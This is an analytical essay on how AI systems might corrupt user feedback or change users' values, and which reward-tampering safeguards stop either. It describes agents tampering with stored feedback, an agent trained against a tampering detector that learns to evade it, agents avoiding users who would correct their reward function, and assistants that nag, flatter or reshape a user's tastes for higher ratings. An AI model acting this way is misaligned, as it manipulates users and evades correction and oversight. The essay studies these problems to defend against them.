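The corrected data follow an official warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Phelan reports that Costello and colleagues had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrections when it issued the warning, so the exact figures are less secure than the general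 finding.

The change in these people lasted for months, spread to new cases and affected their plans. It looks like value change by the waiting and new-case tests, but the dialogues were about whether certain events had happened. Someone who stops believing that officials covered up a murder may drop her plan to join a protest while caring about justice as much as before. Passing the two tests is therefore evidence that a change is more than politeness, but a lasting change of belief will pass them too.

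### Choices that cost something

In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, people talked to an AI system or a professional fundraiser about the charity Save the Children, while a control group talked to an AI system about something neutral. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI system about the charity gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation about the charity had a detectable effect on donations.

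The first donations were actions rather than statements, but 21 pence is a small amount, and some people may have given it to please a likeable stranger. Others probably gave because of what they had just learned, since the researchers had told the AI system to explain what individual donations achieve. A person who learns that a pound does more good than she thought can give more without caring any more about children. The later result also has several possible explanations, because people could have forgotten the facts or lost a concern that was real at the time.

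People can also change what they do without changing what they say, and the reverse. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which conversations with AI systems raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. Across the models, conversation types and persuasion strategies tested, the versions that changed people's attitudes the most did not reliably change their actions the most. How much people learned correlated with changes in their attitudes but not with changes in their behaviour.

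This makes it harder to interpret a mismatch between ratings and choices that require giving something up. If Mira rates outrage pieces +1 and never buys any, the rating may be false, or she may like the pieces but have a tight budget or dislike clutter. The test is more convincing when the choice measures nearly the same thing as the rating. Researchers could give her ten minutes of free reading time and let her choose between the pieces she has just rated and something else she likes, so that reading one means giving up the other.

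### How a false report can become a real attitude

Story F can lead to story V, although we have so far treated them as rivals. The best evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their answer, and then defend the new answer as their own.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two such experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the state should take over running schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had disagreed with a statement now appeared to agree with it. Half the participants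 only read out the position of each mark, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Everyone could change an answer that looked wrong.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. The table shows how far their answers had moved, on a 100-point scale, towards the false answers they had accepted. The figures come from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

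| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only read out the false answer | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also gave reasons for it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

A week later, 41% of these altered answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original view, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers the tablet had not altered. Nobody had argued with the participants or given them any new information about schools or the environment. *The malleability of political attitudes* describes other choice-blindness studies, which Strandberg ran close to real elections to look for effects on voting intentions.

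These are the largest effects in the paper, but they count only the altered answers that participants accepted, and participants more often accepted them on questions where they had been less confident. Counting every altered answer, including those that participants corrected, gives a fairer comparison, because chance determined which answers the tablet altered. The shift relative to unaltered answers was then 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 after a week, which is still substantial.

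The evidence that giving reasons deepens the change is weaker. The researchers chose at random who had to give reasons, but the large difference appears only among the altered answers that people accepted. People who gave reasons corrected the tablet somewhat more often, so the answers they accepted may have been ones they cared less about. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could have been due to chance. How long people spent explaining an accepted answer also made no clear difference.

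Strandberg and colleagues explain the shift by self-perception, the idea that we partly learn our own attitudes by observing what we have said and done, much as we learn other people's. On this account, a false report becomes a real attitude in steps:

1. The record misreports the person's view, which has not changed.
2. The person accepts the record as their own answer.
3. They infer that they must hold this view, and may think of reasons for it.
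4. When someone asks again, they sincerely report the new view.

An AI system trained on these answers would receive corrupted feedback at step 1 and accurate feedback at step 4. The feedback becomes accurate gradually, because the person's attitude shifts as they come to accept the record.

Mira's assistant could set off the same process without tampering with any records. Suppose it nags her into rating an outrage piece +1, and the next day asks what she enjoyed about it. If she has forgotten the nagging, she may see her +1 and come up with a reason she enjoyed the piece. After enough of these exchanges, she may look forward to such pieces. Story F would then have become story V, and someone checking her latest ratings would find nothing wrong.

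An opinionated writing assistant could plausibly have a similar effect. It suggests sentences favouring one side of an issue as someone types. The user might accept a few to save time, sign the text, and later read it as evidence of her own opinion. The experiments don't test this directly, because their participants believed they had given the false answers themselves, whereas someone who accepts a suggestion usually knows where it came from.

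It is also unclear whether participants' values changed. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people may combine the memory of their real answer with the memory of the false one and settle somewhere in between. The new attitude would then rest on a false belief about themselves. Telling participants about the switched answers before the last ratings could have tested this, but the researchers told them only afterwards. They also say little is known about how false feedback about someone's deeper values would affect later attitudes and behaviour. Some research they cite suggests that values change slowly around major life events, or not at all.

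### Distorted judgements in real conversations

The experiments involve brief encounters that researchers designed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team used language models to read and classify the conversations.

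They looked for three ways in which an assistant can lead users away from their own values, and illustrated them with a user deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant may mislead her into thinking that the forest is scrubland, which distorts her *beliefs*. It may leave her with the right facts but pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come first, which distorts her *value judgement*. Or it may write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position, which distorts her *action*. If someone used that comment as feedback, the feedback would be corrupted in the sense used here.

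A distorted value judgement is not quite the same as a changed value. Sharma and colleagues define it as a judgement that is inauthentic to the person's values, by which they mean deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences. If an assistant changed a person's principles and the person then judged something by the new ones, the judgement would match their values and the definition would not apply.

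A transcript usually doesn't reveal what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For example, a user who repeatedly asks the assistant whether she is a good person gives it a chance to replace her judgement with its own. The researchers counted a distortion as *actual* only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

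| | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In typical cases of the second kind, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and they seemed to accept the assistant's firm verdict.

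The finding of no distorted value judgements is weaker than it looks, because the method depended on users recognising the problem and saying so in the same conversation. For example, it detected distorted actions when people sent messages written by the assistant and then complained that "it wasn't me". A user whose values had changed completely would have nothing to complain about, so we would expect to find no such signs whether the assistant had no influence on people's values or had changed them completely.

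Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgements or actions, which did turn up in this sample, received a much smaller share than average, probably because the signs often included regret.

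Training a system directly on these ratings would thus give it some incentive to confirm users' false beliefs and give moral verdicts. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 prompts designed to invite distorting replies to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of distorting replies.

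The study's other limits matter most for detecting changes in values. It covers one company's assistant, the classifier makes mistakes, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. To detect a change in someone's values, researchers would have to ask the same person the same questions over months and compare the answers with those of similar people who didn't use the assistant.

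### Clear cases and mixed cases

None of these studies measured values directly. The table lists what each one measured and which of the five tests it came closest to running.

| Study | What it measured | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Stated agreement with political positions | Waiting (one month) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Stated agreement with policies, and donations | Waiting (about 4.5 to 10 months), costly choice |
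| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Attitudes, and choices to sign petitions | Costly choice |
| Costello and colleagues | Stated beliefs and intentions | Waiting (two months), new cases |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Stated attitudes to policies | Waiting (one week) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of distortion in transcripts, and users' ratings | None |

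Combining the tests gives better evidence than any one of them, because they remove different distortions. Suppose the average rating of outrage pieces among many people like Mira has gone from −1 to +1. Researchers first collect anonymous ratings with the assistant switched off, and the average falls to 0.6. They then correct the assistant's false claims, and it falls to 0.1. Of the original shift of 2, pressure seems to account for 0.4 and false beliefs for 0.5. Value change might explain the remaining 1.1. The anonymous ratings should come first, because people can't forget the correction once they have heard it.

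The 1.1 is only an estimate. It is too high if some people still believe the false claims or press +1 out of habit, and too low if learning about the assistant led some of them to reject a taste they really had. The researchers could check whether the same people still choose outrage pieces months later, even when they have to give something up to do so, and on subjects the assistant never covered.

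Tests would clearly settle some cases. If people rate a piece +1 for the assistant and −1 on an anonymous form the same afternoon, they were responding to pressure. If someone approves of a ticket-booking assistant until she learns that it never booked the ticket, it deceived her. Diana, whose AI trainer nudged her into exercising, is at the other extreme. If she knows exactly how it influenced her and still gets up early to run a year after she stopped using it, it is hard to deny that she now wants to exercise.

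Bob's case is harder because the conspiracy material may have changed both his beliefs and his values. Correcting his beliefs would help separate the two, but even the tailored dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by only about 20% on average. If Bob's belief in a theory fell from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale and he still wanted the material, we couldn't tell whether he wanted it for its own sake or because he still mostly believed the theory.

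The choice-blindness cases would still mix the two even if the tests worked perfectly. Suppose a participant learns that the tablet switched her answer, thinks it over, and decides that she agrees with the new answer. She now knowingly holds an attitude that began as a false record. The tests can show that her current answer is sincere, but not whether she would have come to the same view if the tablet hadn't switched her answer.

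## Why safeguards against corrupted feedback let value change through

Researchers have designed several safeguards that remove a system's incentive to corrupt its feedback. Most delete an arrow from the causal diagram, so that corrupted feedback no longer leads to reward. The remaining arrows determine whether these safeguards also protect Mira's values.

Suppose her assistant can choose between three plans for the next 100 days. It can serve in-depth reports, corrupt her ratings of outrage pieces as in story F, or change her taste for them as in story V. With the same daily numbers as before, the totals depend on what we add up:

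| Total over 100 days | Reports | Outrage, story F | Outrage, story V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ratings | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Value to her, by what she wants on each day | 50 | −100 | 80 |
| Value to her, by what she wants on day 1 | 50 | −100 | −100 |

A system that maximises ratings does equally well by corrupting Mira's feedback (story F) or changing her values (story V), and it does better either way than by serving reports. Scoring the system by what she wants on each day is enough to rule out story F. It doesn't rule out story V, because the assistant can change what she wants. Ruling that out requires a standard the assistant can't change, such as her values on day 1.

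### Direct learning

In direct learning, the system tries to infer and serve the person's values, which it cannot observe, and uses feedback only as evidence about them. Everitt and Hutter's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. This method removes the causal link from feedback to reward. When Mira presses +1, the press gives the assistant no reward, only information about what she wants.

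If her values are fixed, the assistant can't expect to push its own estimate of them up or down. Let $V$ be the value of an outrage piece to Mira, $a$ the assistant's action and $D$ the feedback that follows. Then

$$E\big[\,E[V \mid D, a]\;\big|\;a\,\big] \;=\; E[V \mid a] \;=\; E[V]$$

The left-hand side is the estimate the assistant expects to have after seeing her feedback. The first equality holds because, by a general rule of probability, revised estimates average out to the estimate before the evidence came in. The second holds because the action doesn't affect $V$. Everitt and Hutter state the idea in words and use Armstrong and colleagues' term *uninfluenceable* for a learning process with this property.

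For example, if the assistant initially assigns a 20% chance that Mira values outrage pieces at +1 and an 80% chance that she values them at −1, its estimate is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If it asks her honestly, the estimate will move to +1 in 20% of cases and to −1 in 80%, which averages −0.6. If it flatters her so heavily that she would answer +1 whatever her values were, her answer contains no information about them and the estimate stays at −0.6.

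Flattery also wastes a chance to learn what she likes. After an honest answer, the assistant can serve outrage pieces if she likes them and reports if she doesn't, which is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 a day on average. Without the answer, the best it can do is serve reports, which are worth 0.5 a day. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep her feedback informative. Everitt and Hutter show that, under their assumptions, gaining information is the only reason a direct-learning agent has to influence feedback. In their world of rocks and diamonds, the agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible. They warn that a system could also seek information in harmful ways, such as by interrogating the user.

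The flattery example works only because the designer has given the assistant a correct model of how flattery affects answers. An assistant that took flattered answers at face value would still fall for story F. But suppose the model is perfect. The argument also needs $V$ to be fixed, and once the assistant's actions can affect Mira's later values, the second equality fails. The assistant still can't expect to mislead itself about what she wants, but it can change what she wants. This opens the path

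$$\text{items shown} \to \text{Mira's later values} \to \text{reward}$$

This path doesn't go through her feedback, so protecting the feedback can't block it. An assistant that knows her current values perfectly scores story F at −100, reports at 50 and story V at 80, so it rejects the plan to corrupt her feedback and chooses the plan to change her values.

More accurate knowledge can even make matters worse. Suppose the assistant believes outrage would change Mira's values with probability $q$, and would otherwise only distort her ratings. The outrage plan is then worth $80q - 100(1-q)$ on average, which exceeds the 50 from serving reports only if $q$ is above about 0.83. An assistant less sure than that would serve reports, but if it learned that outrage would change her values, it would switch to outrage.

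A designer could instead leave the assistant with a model in which values never change. The assistant would then have no reason to change them, but it would misread people whose values do change. Suppose it assumes that each rating is correct 90% of the time and starts with even odds on whether Mira likes outrage pieces. She rates ten pieces that she found elsewhere at −1. Then a new circle of friends changes her taste, and she rates the next ten at +1. The two sets cancel out, so after one more +1, the assistant is 90% sure that she has liked outrage pieces all along.

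### Current-reward optimisation

A system can also judge all future outcomes by the reward function in force now. Everitt and Hutter think that Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. An agent deciding at time $k$ replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

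Current-reward optimisation removes the arrow from later reward functions to later rewards. If Mira's values are the reward function, then on day 1 the assistant scores the outrage plan at −100 in both stories and serves reports. It therefore resists story V on day 1, unlike direct learning. It also resists story F, as long as the assistant knows what she wants on day 1.

But on later days the assistant will use later reward functions, and the plans it makes on different days can conflict. An agent in the grid world might spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area, then take them out again to make room for diamonds after its reward function is updated. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways of handling this time inconsistency (TI), which they call TI-considering and TI-ignoring.

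A TI-considering agent takes into account that it will act on different reward functions later, so it has a reason to stop its reward function from changing. When its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, the agent avoids the user who would correct the function and keeps collecting rocks. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. It has no reason to resist or cause a correction, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

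A TI-considering assistant would have a reason to keep Mira's tastes as they are, even if her own reading would have changed them. A TI-ignoring assistant would not protect her tastes. If its choice of articles happened to give her a taste for outrage, it would start serving that taste the next morning.

Both versions rely on the assumption that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it doesn't affect the world except through the agent's own actions. Everitt and Hutter give an example of how this can fail, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Designers may be able to keep the settings of a program private, but a person's values affect what she buys, what she says and how she votes. This leaves the path

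$$\text{items shown} \to \text{Mira's later values} \to \text{what Mira does} \to \text{the world} \to \text{reward}$$

Suppose that on day 1 Mira also values saving her local library at 200. Steady outrage pieces about the council would give her a taste for them and turn her into a fierce campaigner, raising the chance of saving the library from 10% to 90%. By her day-1 values, the outrage plan is worth −100 + 180 = 80, while reports are worth 50 + 20 = 70. The assistant therefore chooses the plan that changes her values, because it makes her much better at saving the library, which she already wanted on day 1.

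She might accept that bargain or find it horrifying, but the score doesn't include her opinion of it. Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on later reward functions. But people often care about what they will come to want. If the designer adds this concern to the score, the assistant has a reason to prevent changes in her values, including good ones.

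Carroll and colleagues analyse a stricter version, in which the system judges everything by the person's initial values for the whole period. They suggest that this can happen when developers train a reward model once and then optimise a system against it. Later changes in the person's values can't raise the score, which makes this version seem safe, but the system can still lead the person away from their initial values.

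In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. By his initial values, the best plan is to make him a poet and keep him one. Once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike it, and each further step scores −10 by his new values. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial values. A TI-ignoring assistant would stop at that point because it uses his current values, but it would already have encouraged him into the life he dislikes.

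Judging by initial values can also lock them in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. The best plan by those values is to keep showing him conspiracy material. If he somehow returned to his original state and no longer wanted any, the best plan would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would ask for the same material as long as he was still a conspiracy theorist. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

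### Counterfactual reward

Counterfactual reward cuts the arrow from the system's actions to the feedback that determines its reward. The designer chooses a baseline policy, such as serving an ordinary mix of news. The system predicts what reward function the person's feedback would have produced under that policy, $\tilde\Theta_t$, and uses it to judge what really happens:

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$$

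In Everitt and Hutter's grid world, the baseline policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that under this policy the user would have told it to value diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Unlike in direct learning, the designer doesn't need to specify how the user's wants give rise to feedback. The system can learn to predict the feedback from data, provided that the causes of feedback are stable and work the same way under the baseline policy as in reality.

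If Mira had received ordinary news, she would have kept rating outrage pieces −1. The assistant therefore scores the outrage plan at −100 in both stories and serves reports. Counterfactual reward removes the direct benefit of making her easier to please, whether by distorting her ratings or by changing what she wants. It also handles changes unrelated to the assistant better than her day-1 values do. If a new job would have made her interested in finance, the prediction can include that interest.

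This safeguard doesn't stop the assistant from gaining by changing what Mira does. She would have wanted to save the library under the baseline policy too, so the sum in that example is the same, and the assistant still does best by turning her into a campaigner. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a system that judges Derek by the values he would have had without it still turns him into a poet.

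The method can also ignore changes that people welcome. Everitt and Hutter note that the agent may disregard a real update if the user would not have made it under the baseline policy. For example, Mira might discover opera through a review the assistant recommended. If she wouldn't have seen that review in the ordinary mix of news, opera gets no credit, however often she asks for it. Predicting what she would have been like without the assistant is also likely to get harder over time, because after two years of using it there may be little evidence to base the prediction on.

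Everitt and Hutter propose limiting the damage from such errors by designing the agent not to resist changes to the learning process itself, so that the user could replace a process that had gone wrong. That helps when Mira can see the problem. But if the assistant has unintentionally changed her values, she may be content with the result and see no reason to replace the process.

### Decoupled approval

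The safeguards so far rely on the system having a good model of the person, or of what she would have said. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that fits more easily into ordinary training. A person rates possible actions by how much she approves of them, taking their long-term consequences into account. The system favours the action with the highest approval now and ignores approval it might receive later.

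This alone doesn't stop an action from corrupting its own rating. Suppose Mira's true approval is +1 for serving a report and −1 for nagging her, but nagging adds 5 to whatever rating she gives next. If the assistant always asks about the action it has just taken, reports score 1 and nagging scores −1 + 5 = 4, so it learns to nag.

In decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks about the other. If the assistant nags with probability $p$, the average ratings are

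$$\text{report: } 1 + 5p \qquad\qquad \text{nagging: } -1 + 5p$$

Nagging inflates both ratings equally, so reports stay ahead by 2 whatever $p$ is. The method has cut the arrow from an action to the rating of that action.

The general proof works in the same way. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, let $c$ be the amount that corruption adds, and let $\pi(k \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy chooses $k$. In one common kind of training, the average adjustment to the policy is

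$$E\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] \;=\; E\big[\delta\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] \;+\; E[c]\;E\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction of adjustment that makes $k$ more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The last term therefore disappears, so on average the system learns as if nobody had corrupted its feedback.

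Separating $c$ from the rest requires the corruption to be the same whatever action the system asks about. Uesato and colleagues say this requirement is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. If nagging raised only the ratings of nagging, reports would score 1 and nagging would score $-1 + 5p$ on average, so nagging would score higher whenever $p$ was above 0.4. An assistant that rarely nagged at first would learn to stop, while one that nagged half the time would learn to do it more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee still holds when such actions are rare enough, but haven't proved it.

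Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in the distance between two blocks that the agent can push, carry or throw (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. The agent can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards.

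| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison: true rewards that the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

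Most of the improvement came with the switch from rewards to approval. An agent that ignores later approval has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but it does pick them up when it is already next to them. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with Q-learning, and to the level of the comparison agent with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The comparison agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so.

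The result is encouraging for preventing feedback corruption, particularly because the blocks probably don't satisfy the proof's strict assumption. But no people took part, and the network that gave approval could accurately estimate the long-run value of every action. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a person may find it hard to judge an action that the system never carries out.

The experiment's implications for values are less clear. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, but moving the other corrupts all later ones, and Kumar and colleagues intend this lasting corruption to stand for a change in the user's preferences. They argue that changing the function that produces feedback is no different from changing each piece of feedback, if the resulting feedback is the same. That is true for the learning algorithm. But moving the blocks doesn't change what the apples are worth,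 so the old standard remains correct. In their example of a personal assistant, they similarly define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation". By that definition, the change in story V is corruption from the start.

Approval does protect Mira against a planned campaign. If the assistant asks on day 1 about serving outrage pieces, she answers −1, and the assistant gets no credit for her +1 ratings from day 11 onwards. This protection comes from ignoring later approval. Decoupling adds nothing to it, because once her values have changed, she honestly approves of outrage pieces, whichever action the assistant asks about.

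Mira's values can also drift without a plan to change them. Suppose that each day she gives the highest approval to articles slightly angrier than she is used to, and each article gets her used to a little more anger. After 50 days she could be reading articles that would have appalled her at the start, even though she approved of every step. Her approval would prevent this only if she foresaw the cumulative effect and rated the early articles lower because of it.

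### Better-informed evaluators

One remedy for deception is to have AI systems help the evaluator. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. An AI critic points out faults in an answer to the evaluator. In amplification, the system in training helps its own supervisor. Uesato and colleagues suggest debate and amplification as ways to get more accurate approval. All three methods are meant to keep the system's actions from giving the evaluator false beliefs.

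This could help in many of the earlier cases of feedback corruption. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, a critic that found the passage contradicting an answer could have kept some hurried readers from approving the answer. A critic would help less against pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging already knows the piece is bad.

Help from AI systems works only if it brings the evaluator closer to the truth. A judge can't rely on sensing when someone is making things up, since people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments were almost unable to do so. But those conversations had no opponent with a reason to expose false claims, so they don't show that debate fails. Correcting a false belief may also only partly succeed, as in Costello and colleagues' dialogues about conspiracy theories.

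A system can also learn to get past a critic that worked well in a test. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering in their 3D world. They tested it on an agent not used in its training, and it caught every episode in which the agent tampered. They then trained a new agent, penalizing it whenever the detector flagged possible tampering and ending the episode if the signal was strong. The new agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

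Suppose, though, that the critic is perfect and Mira learns everything about each outrage piece before rating it. In story F, her ratings return to −1 if the assistant's influence worked through deception. In story V, they stay at +1 because she enjoys the piece even though she knows it exists to make her angry.

Better information can prevent some changes in values if someone foresees them and asks the person beforehand. On day 1, a critic could warn her that ten days of outrage pieces would give her a taste for them, and she could reject the whole plan while she still objects to it. The same warning on day 11 may not bother her. A debate about which of her tastes to trust could also influence those tastes, since both sides would be trying to affect what she wants.

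### What an audit would find

Suppose an auditor could measure each day what an outrage piece is really worth to Mira, which no safeguard can do for certain. The auditor subtracts this value from her rating.

| | Gap on days 1–10 | Gap from day 11 | Total gap over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story F | 0 | 2 a day | 180 |
| Story V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit would expose story F on day 11, but it would never find anything wrong in story V. A more accurate or more frequent audit wouldn't help, because it would still compare ratings with the person's current values, and in story V these always agree.

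The auditor could instead compare her ratings with her day-1 values, much as Kumar and colleagues measure corruption against preferences before any manipulation. Both stories would then show a gap of 2 a day, but many changes that people welcome would too. If Diana scored exercise at −1 before her AI trainer nudged her into it and at +1 afterwards, the audit would flag the trainer just as it flags Mira's assistant.

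### Do the known remedies carry over?

Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose simulated recommender learned to polarise its users, considered whether remedies for reward tampering would also work against user tampering, and concluded that most would not. They reject direct learning, counterfactual reward and the TI-considering version of current-reward optimisation because, they say, all three need a condition called *uninformativity*, which requires that the hidden quantity the system is trying to serve not influence the next state of the world. A recommender does not meet this condition, because the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which influence her clicks, and the system's record of the world consists largely of clicks. If the designer removed the clicks, the system would have nothing to learn from.

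We can test this argument by supposing that Mira's interests influence her clicks but never change. Uninformativity then fails as Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, but a direct-learning assistant still has no reason to corrupt her feedback, because the feedback can affect its reward only by informing its choices. In Everitt and Hutter's analysis, uninformativity ensures that feedback gives information only about what the person wants. Without uninformativity, the assistant may also value feedback that helps it predict the rest of the world, which is a much milder problem.

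Direct learning fails because recommendations can change the user's interests, which is another difference that Kasirzadeh and Evans list. The 100-day calculation shows this, since the assistant chooses story V even when it knows Mira's values perfectly and has nothing left to learn from her clicks. Their conclusion about direct learning is therefore correct, but the problem doesn't come from a failure of the uninformativity condition.

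Their rejection of counterfactual reward is right for the usual kind of recommender, whose reward function would count clicks the same way under any baseline policy. Using the counterfactual reward function therefore changes nothing, and the system still gains from a polarised user's extra clicks. But a designer could replace the click count with a prediction of how Mira would have judged each item under the baseline policy. This version rejects story V, so their argument is too strong for a redesigned system.

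If the person's values take the place of the reward function, the TI-considering version has a reason to keep her values as they are. This could harm her by holding back changes she would welcome, but it is nearly the opposite of the polarisation that Kasirzadeh and Evans found.

Kasirzadeh and Evans consider the TI-ignoring version more promising because it doesn't need uninformativity. The system would model the user's interests at the start and score each recommendation by the engagement this model predicts, instead of by her actual clicks. However, Everitt and Hutter's guarantee for this version requires the reward function to be private, and the arrow from the user's interests to the next state of the world violates that assumption too. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this arrow to reject the other remedies but don't discuss how it affects this one.

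How much this matters depends on what the system scores. If it scores each item by a fixed model of Mira's day-1 interests, her later clicks can't affect the score, so the system gains nothing by changing her. If the model also uses her recent clicks to predict how she will respond, changing her interests changes her clicks, which changes the score. The same is true of an assistant that scores wider outcomes, as in the library example. The remedy could therefore work for a narrow recommender and fail for a general assistant.

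Kasirzadeh and Evans also raise two practical problems. Nobody knows how to build a sufficiently detailed model of a user's interests, or how to let that model evolve naturally without tying it to behaviour that the system may have influenced. A user who became interested in politics on her own might still be shown few political articles because the model was out of date. They conclude that there is no "quick fix", and they are right, even though some of the remedies achieve more than they acknowledge.

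Four of the five safeguards can prevent some value change. Under current-reward optimisation and counterfactual reward, a system gains nothing by making someone easier to please, but it can still gain by changing her so that she will act differently. Approval removes the benefit of a long campaign to change her, but her values may still drift gradually. Better-informed evaluators help only with changes that someone foresees, and direct learning offers no protection if the system serves her values as they change.

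| Safeguard | Arrow it cuts | What it assumes | Does it stop feedback corruption? | Does it stop value change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | Feedback to reward | Fixed values, and a correct model of how they produce feedback | Yes | No |
| Current-reward optimisation | Later reward functions to reward | An accurate reward function now, which affects the world only through the system's actions | Yes, for later feedback | Partly; it can also lock values in |
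| Counterfactual reward | The system's actions to the feedback that sets its reward | Good predictions of feedback under a harmless baseline policy | Yes | Partly; it can also ignore welcome changes |
| Decoupled approval | An action to the rating of that action | Accurate approval, and corruption that affects all ratings equally | Mostly | Partly; it stops planned campaigns but not drift |
| Better-informed evaluators | The system's actions to false beliefs | Help that brings evaluators closer to the truth | Deception, but not pressure | Only if someone foresees the change and asks beforehand |

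## Safeguards aimed at value change, and what they cost

To stop an AI system from steering someone's values, a designer needs an account of how those values would have developed without the system. With this baseline, the designer can leave the system's influence on the person out of its score, penalize that influence, or forbid it. Each option has drawbacks, usually including the loss of some changes the person would have welcomed.

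### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the difficulty of writing a reward for what people should want. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are delicate because designers may have no defensible way to rank them. An asset's market price can also be delicate, because the law may ban rewarding a system for moving it.

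Their method doesn't look for the right reward for Mira's values. It removes the assistant's reasons to influence them:

1. Split the world into the delicate part $Z$, here Mira's values, and everything else.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$, such as serving an ordinary mix of news.
3. Predict how her values would develop under the default. Call this course $Z(\bar a)$.
4. Score each possible action $a$ by the reward it would bring if her values followed $Z(\bar a)$ whatever the assistant did.

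If $U$ is the total reward, an ordinary agent and an agent with a path-specific objective choose the action $a$ that maximises, respectively,

$$E[\,U(a, Z(a))\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[\,U(a, Z(\bar a))\,]$$

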